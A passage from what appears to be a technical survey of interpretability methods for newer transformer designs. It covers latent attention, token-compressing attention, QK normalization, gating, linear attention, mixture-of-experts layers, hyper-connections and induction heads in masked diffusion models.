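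Weight analysis also works at full scale. Feng and Li (2026), in *Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention*, examined all 15,936 heads of six models with 2.8 to 235 billion parameters. They looked for heads whose OV matrix T satisfies T² ≈ αT for some number α, so that applying the head's map twice gives nearly a multiple of applying it once. Between 4% and 8% of the heads in each model met this condition. When Feng and Li paired each W_O with a different W_V from the same layer, none of the resulting matrices met it, so training must have matched the two matrices.

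If head j has this property exactly and shares W_V with head i, then T_i T_j = α_j T_i. Feng and Li confirmed an approximate version in seven models. The product T_i T_j doesn't describe a path through the model, though, because heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output as input. The property's effect on the model's predictions is still unclear.

### Latent attention

DeepSeek's latent attention sends keys and values through a narrow channel that all heads in a layer share. The layer multiplies x_j by a matrix W_D and divides by a normalization scale c_j. Each head then makes its key with W_UK and its value with W_UV. A separate part of the key, which bypasses the channel, carries the rotary encoding. Leaving aside a similar compression of the queries, the score is

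s_ij = x_i^T W_Q^T W_UK W_D x_j / c_j + x_i^T W_QR^T R(j − i) W_KR x_j

where W_QR and W_KR make the rotating parts. The first term contains no rotation. Its QK table is therefore valid at every distance, apart from the scale, which makes matching by content easier to study than with ordinary rotary encoding.

In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 24-layer model of this kind with 114 million parameters, using children's stories in the last stage of training. Its channel has 128 dimensions, while eight ordinary heads of width 64 could together read 512. On average, 59 directions accounted for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values of W_D, so the model seems to need less than half of the channel.

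They also trained linear classifiers to extract information from the channel and from the residual stream at layer 12:

| Property | Channel | Residual stream | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the token a character in the story? | 95.5% | 95.5% | not given |
| Which token is it? | 73.4% | 96.5% | near 0% |
| Which of 16 position ranges is it in? | 21.7% | 37.2% | 6.25% |

S and colleagues conclude that the channel carries content and discards position. The results support a weaker claim, since 21.7% is more than three times chance and position wasn't easy to read from the stream itself.

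They found five induction heads, all in layer 12, and suggest that the shared channel forces such heads into one layer. But they had no matching model with ordinary attention for comparison. Each layer also has its own channel, so it isn't obvious why sharing within a layer would have this effect. The more useful result is that previous-token and induction heads still appear.

### Attention to blends of tokens

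DeepSeek-V4 also compresses the text. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two kinds of attention layer. The first pools small groups of tokens into single entries and lets each position attend only to the entries that a separate scoring step ranks highest. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* gives a compression factor of 4 for this kind. Neighboring entries overlap, so each one blends eight tokens. The second pools much larger groups and lets each position attend to all the resulting entries.

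In the table above, b runs over entries, and S_bj is a diagonal matrix that gives the weight of token j in each coordinate of entry b. If we hold the attention weights, pooling weights and normalization scales fixed at their recorded values, the layer is linear again. But a single set of attention weights over tokens can no longer describe a head, because each coordinate has its own weights.

Each entry also serves as both key and value, so the same matrix W_KV appears in both circuits:

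W_QK = W_Q^T W_KV and W_OV = W_O W_KV

An ordinary induction head matches on one subspace ("preceded by A") and copies from another ("this is B"). In this design, one shared vector has to hold both pieces of information. A head can attend to exactly the previous token only through an extra window of recent, uncompressed tokens.

The selection step creates a new problem for gradient methods. A small change in the residual stream can drop an entry from the list and remove its whole contribution at once, and a derivative does not capture this jump.

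Plain sliding-window attention is much simpler, because it only sets A_ij to zero beyond a fixed distance. If a model has only sliding-window layers, information from further back can arrive only in several steps, which requires composition between heads.

### Normalized queries and keys

Many designs normalize queries and keys just before taking their dot product, which keeps scores from growing too large. We can fold the learned scales into W_Q and W_K. The formula in *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) then becomes, apart from rotation and a constant factor,

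s_ij = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j / (S_i S_j)

where S_i and S_j are the root mean squares of the original query and key. The numerator is bilinear, but the score isn't.

Suppose the query and the key are both (1, 0), so their score is 1. Another feature at the source then adds (0, 3) to the key. Without normalization, the score stays at 1, because the addition is perpendicular to the query. If the query and key are each normalized to length 1, the score falls to 1/√10, about 0.32. The feature therefore reduces the score by about two thirds, even though its entry in W_QK is zero for this query.

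On a recorded run, we can hold S_i and S_j fixed and split the score into feature pairs again. All the terms for one pair of positions have the same divisor, so their ranking doesn't change. Comparing terms from different source positions is less reliable because each position has its own S_j.

The lengths of queries and keys also carry information. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) explains that a longer query makes attention sharper, and a longer key makes a token count for more with every query. Normalization removes much of this information. In a toy task in *QUEST* (2026), attention with normalized queries and keys had a success rate of about 0%. However, the lengths of the input vectors were a clue in that task, so language models may lose much less.

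Normalization usefully limits how large attention scores can get. In a head of width 128 with learned scales of 1, each query and key vector has length √128, so the score after the usual division by √128 can't exceed √128, or about 11.3. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) points out that the learned scales now control the range directly, so models can raise this limit.

### Gates and linear attention

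An output gate multiplies each coordinate of a head's result by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the destination:

h(x)_i = W_O G_i Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) writes the gate as a diagonal matrix G_i. When G_i is fixed at its recorded value, the head is linear, but its OV matrix is different at every destination. An earlier head can also affect the gate, which adds a fourth kind of composition to the usual three.

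The gate also makes the individual coordinates of a value vector meaningful, which they were not in GPT-2. For an invertible matrix M, replacing W_V with M W_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹ now generally changes the output unless M is diagonal. The singular vectors of W_O W_V may therefore mix coordinates that the gate scales differently.

Gates can remove most of a head's attention result. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), gating reduced the average absolute value of this result from 0.71 to 0.05. A measurement taken before the gate would therefore greatly overstate how much the heads add to the residual stream. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) notes that gating also lets a head switch off without an attention sink.

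Linear attention drops softmax. In the simplest version, A_ij = q_i · k_j, and the result is

Σ_j (q_i · k_j) v_j = (Σ_j v_j k_j^T) q_i

The model can keep the sum in the brackets as one small matrix instead of storing every key and value. For interpretation, this removes the competition between tokens that softmax creates. The weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1.

Some versions also erase old information as they write new information. If each new key k_m first removes a share β_m of what the matrix stores along that key's direction, the weight becomes

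A_ij = β_j k_j^T (I − β_(j+1) k_(j+1) k_(j+1)^T) … (I − β_i k_i k_i^T) q_i

for keys of length 1. This is still a single number, so the head keeps the form A ⊗ W_OV. But the weight now depends on every key between the two positions, and a QK table for pairs of tokens can't describe it.

### Experts and parallel blocks

The gated neurons of current MLP layers pose the same obstacle as ordinary ones. Mixture-of-experts layers add a choice of path. Such a layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token:

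output = Σ_e p_e(x) MLP_e(x)

where p_e(x) is zero for every expert the router doesn't select. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, about 3%, for any one token. Recording the router's choices and weights leaves ordinary MLPs to analyze on that text. As with selected entries, a small change in the stream can switch experts abruptly.

The first few layers of DeepSeek-V4 are an exception. In those layers, a fixed function of the token's ID determines which experts process it, so we can know the experts in advance, whatever the context.

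Attention weights remain readable in such models. Feng and Li's survey includes Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model, and their method needed no change for it.

Some models run attention and the MLP in parallel, so a block computes x + attn(x) + mlp(x), and the MLP can't read what the attention heads in its own block write. Counting the MLP as one step, an ordinary block with 12 heads has 13 × 2 = 26 routes through it, while a parallel block has only 14. Researchers have found induction heads and measured composition in the Pythia models, which use this parallel design.

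### Several residual streams

Hyper-connections change the residual stream itself. The model keeps n streams at each position, usually four, as the rows of a table X. A layer F reads a weighted sum of the streams and writes its output back to all of them:

X_new = B X + c F(a X)

Here a is a row of reading weights, c is a column of writing weights, and B is an n × n matrix that mixes the streams. An ordinary transformer passes the old stream through unchanged, but this design multiplies the streams by a B at every layer. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that the identity path then becomes the product of these matrices.

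With two streams that treat each other symmetrically, the product might look like this:

| | Share that stays | Share that moves to the other stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First layer, B_1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second layer, B_2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both layers, B_2 B_1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The 0.74 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1. If an embedding starts in stream 1 and the unembedding reads the streams with weights 1 and 0.5, the direct path is 1 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.87 times W_U W_E.

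The mixing matrices act on whole streams and treat every coordinate alike. The part of layer m's input that comes from layer l's output o_l is therefore

(a_m B_(m−1) … B_(l+1) c_l) o_l

and the bracket is a single number. Virtual weights keep their form and only gain a factor. The factor varies from token to token, because the model computes a, B and c partly from the streams, so we have to record it on a run like an attention weight. Designs such as MUDDFormer, in which a layer takes a weighted sum of earlier layers' outputs directly, fit the same description.

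The factors can be very large if nothing limits B. In a 27-billion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues found that the product of the matrices amplified signals up to about 3,000 times. Their manifold-constrained version, which DeepSeek-V4 uses, requires every row and column of B to add up to 1, with no negative entries. Products of such matrices have the same property. This reduced the largest gain to about 1.6. The gain would be 1 if the constraint held exactly, but the procedure that enforces it stops after 20 steps.

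*Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that the trained matrices in such models stay close to the identity, so little mixing happens at any one layer, but the mixing adds up over many layers. If two streams exchange 1% of their contents at each of 60 layers, 65% of what starts in a stream is in that stream at the end.

Using a lens also requires choosing how to combine the streams before unembedding them. *mHC-SSM* (2026), which applies the idea to a state-space model, learns a weight for each stream and sums the weighted streams before the final normalization. These weights may not suit the middle layers.

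In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a manifold-constrained model with 781 million parameters and four streams. They recorded the mixing matrices, set two streams to zero at one layer, and then restored one of the two. With streams 1 and 3 at zero, restoring only stream 3 undid an average of 82% of the change in the model's predictions, while restoring only stream 1 undid 67%. They did not find any pair in which the model needed both streams, so much of the information is redundant.

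This study examines whole streams in one fairly weak model, which passed the researchers' knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. It shows that recording the mixing matrices works in practice, but it doesn't trace a circuit.

### Induction in diffusion models

Masked diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens, keep the transformer's layers but let each position attend in both directions. *Induction in Both Directions*, from July 2026, compares small attention-only models trained this way with otherwise identical left-to-right models.

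Both kinds of model needed at least two layers for induction. In the diffusion models, one first-layer head collects the token to the left of each position and another collects the token to the right. Second-layer heads then attend to a position with the same neighbor and copy the token from it. This requires both K-composition and Q-composition, with the same first-layer head supplying the key and the query. The attention-score term for this combination was between 2.7 and 8.3, while every other term was below 2.4.

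The researchers also built prompts in which the left neighbor pointed to one answer and the right neighbor to another. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Removing the head that collects left neighbors shifted the prediction toward the answer on the right, and removing the other head shifted it toward the answer on the left.

The induction score is how much a repetition raises the log-probability of the right token. With context on both sides, the two-layer diffusion models scored 4.39, compared with 3.46 for the left-to-right models. The diffusion models scored 2.23 with only the left side visible, so their advantage comes from having context on both sides rather than from a better mechanism.

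Path expansion and the split into QK and OV circuits worked without modification. But the weight analysis used model versions without layer normalization, and the test texts were random tokens, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to large diffusion models with MLPs.

The same models also compute the share of tokens in the whole text that are masked and still have to be filled in, although nobody gave them this number. Left-to-right models don't need it. After the first attention layer, a linear classifier could estimate the share from a single position. When the researchers copied this information from a heavily masked text into a lightly masked one, the model became less certain, on average by 40% of the full difference between the two texts.
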